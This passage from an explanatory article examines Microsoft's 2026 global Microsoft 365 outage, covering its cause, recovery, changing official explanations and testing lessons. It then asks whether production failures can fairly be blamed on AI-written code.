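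The same process hampered recovery, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server that came back. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers had established by 19:20 UTC that the cause was missing servers and not a spike in traffic. Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so the engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to service.

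At 07:20 UTC the next morning, Microsoft reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the active impact ended at 16:10, almost 24 hours after it began.

Microsoft found no permanently lost business emails, but the delay still caused harm. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, general practices and community health services, that some operations were cancelled, and that urgent cancer referrals were disrupted. It also cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

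Microsoft's explanation changed during the investigation. The company first attributed the incident to an earlier network capacity upgrade. Lamanna's summary of 16 November attributed the missing 14 per cent to an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. His summary also gave the figure of 80 per cent without limiting it to North America. Lessons drawn within a week of an outage may therefore rest on details that the company later corrects.

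The company did not change its position that AI played no part in the outage. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue* quotes its statement that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", and El Cronista reports that the final report also ruled out AI tools. The outage is therefore no evidence about the quality of AI-written code. It does show that any change can pass its tests and still contain a defect, since the load tests and the staged release would have missed this one whoever had written it.

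### Could a better test have found the defect?

Microsoft describes the outage's combination of reduced capacity, redirected Teams traffic and peak demand as within normal operating limits, although Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) calls the outage a perfect storm. The company had designed its systems to move Teams between gateways. Its testers could have specified a load test in advance with peak traffic, Teams on the shared gateway, a seventh of the servers missing and the newest machines in use.

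That test is easier to identify in hindsight. A system with ten such unusual conditions has 120 possible combinations of three, and before November nobody knew which combination mattered. Testers can reasonably start with the conditions that the system's own emergency procedures create, because those occur when something else has already gone wrong.

Much of Microsoft's repair plan would limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. The company intends to shrink failure zones, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams responds to failures. It also plans load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some requests so it can complete the rest. These measures seem a sound priority because they could also help against a different defect.

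Jason Henderson, who heads the core Microsoft 365 group, wants urgent security fixes to reach the whole world safely within an hour of detection, according to IBTimes UK. In a separate incident, an urgent fix had taken five to six days. An hour leaves little time to observe a canary, but attackers can use a security hole for as long as it stays open. That urgency doesn't justify skipping steps for a change that only makes a page faster.

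### Watching a change after full release

Full release exposes a change to conditions and request volumes that no test can match. At 90 requests a second, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 appears about 32 times an hour. Real traffic also includes cases the testers didn't imagine, but someone has to keep watching long enough to see them. How long depends on the change. The period should include the end of a month for billing code, and a day when another service fails for a gateway.

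Operators can sometimes direct extra traffic to a few servers to see how the new version handles peak load before a real peak arrives. They can stop as soon as response times climb. This still exposes customers to some risk, but at a time when engineers are watching and the other servers have spare capacity.

Full release also removes the comparison group. If failures rise the following week, the cause may be the change, a sale or a fault at a supplier, and operators have only earlier weeks to compare with. A company can avoid this by keeping a few randomly chosen servers on the old version for longer.

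If Microsoft had kept some gateways on the code from before July, its engineers might have noticed that those servers stayed up and suspected the fix sooner. But redirected traffic could have overwhelmed the old servers too. Keeping two versions also takes work, and users on the old one go without the fix.

The greater drawback is that customers discover the faults, and they haven't agreed to be testers. For example, a gateway fault might delay a patient's referral. Monitoring a system in production is therefore a reasonable way to catch faults that earlier tests missed, but a poor substitute for tests the company could have run before release.

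### Failures blamed on AI

Even after a failure, it can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to it. When Amazon had several outages in 2026, the Financial Times cited an internal note that linked AI-assisted changes to a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

The two accounts may differ partly because an AI-assisted change doesn't always involve AI-written code. For example, an engineer may follow an AI system's bad advice but type the command personally. An internal note may also list suspected causes that a later review rejects. Amazon knows more about the incidents than any outsider, but it sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of the changes, and the outages are weak evidence either way about how often AI-written code fails.

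Surveys can't settle whether AI-generated code causes more failures in production either. Companies that sell testing, monitoring or security software ask engineers and managers whether it has caused such failures, and a high figure helps to sell their products. Respondents report what they remember or believe, and may not know which lines an AI system wrote. Those who have had a bad experience may also be more likely to respond. If half of respondents report a failure, that doesn't establish what share of AI-written or human-written changes fail. It also doesn't show that the AI system caused the failure, rather than a rushed review or a missing test.

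Published incident reports are better evidence about single failures, but they leave out the changes that worked. In an invented example, a company made 1,000 changes in a quarter, 700 of them written by AI systems, and 12 of its 20 production failures came from those 700. The AI-written changes failed less often than the others (1.7 per cent compared with 2.7 per cent), but the incident reports alone would show only that AI-written code caused 60 per cent of the failures.

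That doesn't show that the AI system writes safer changes than people do. With only 20 failures, the difference could easily be due to chance. The company may also have kept its riskiest work for people. A fair comparison needs many changes of similar size and difficulty, ideally with tasks randomly assigned to people or AI systems. It also needs a record, made before anything breaks, of whether an AI system wrote the code, advised the engineer or ran the command.
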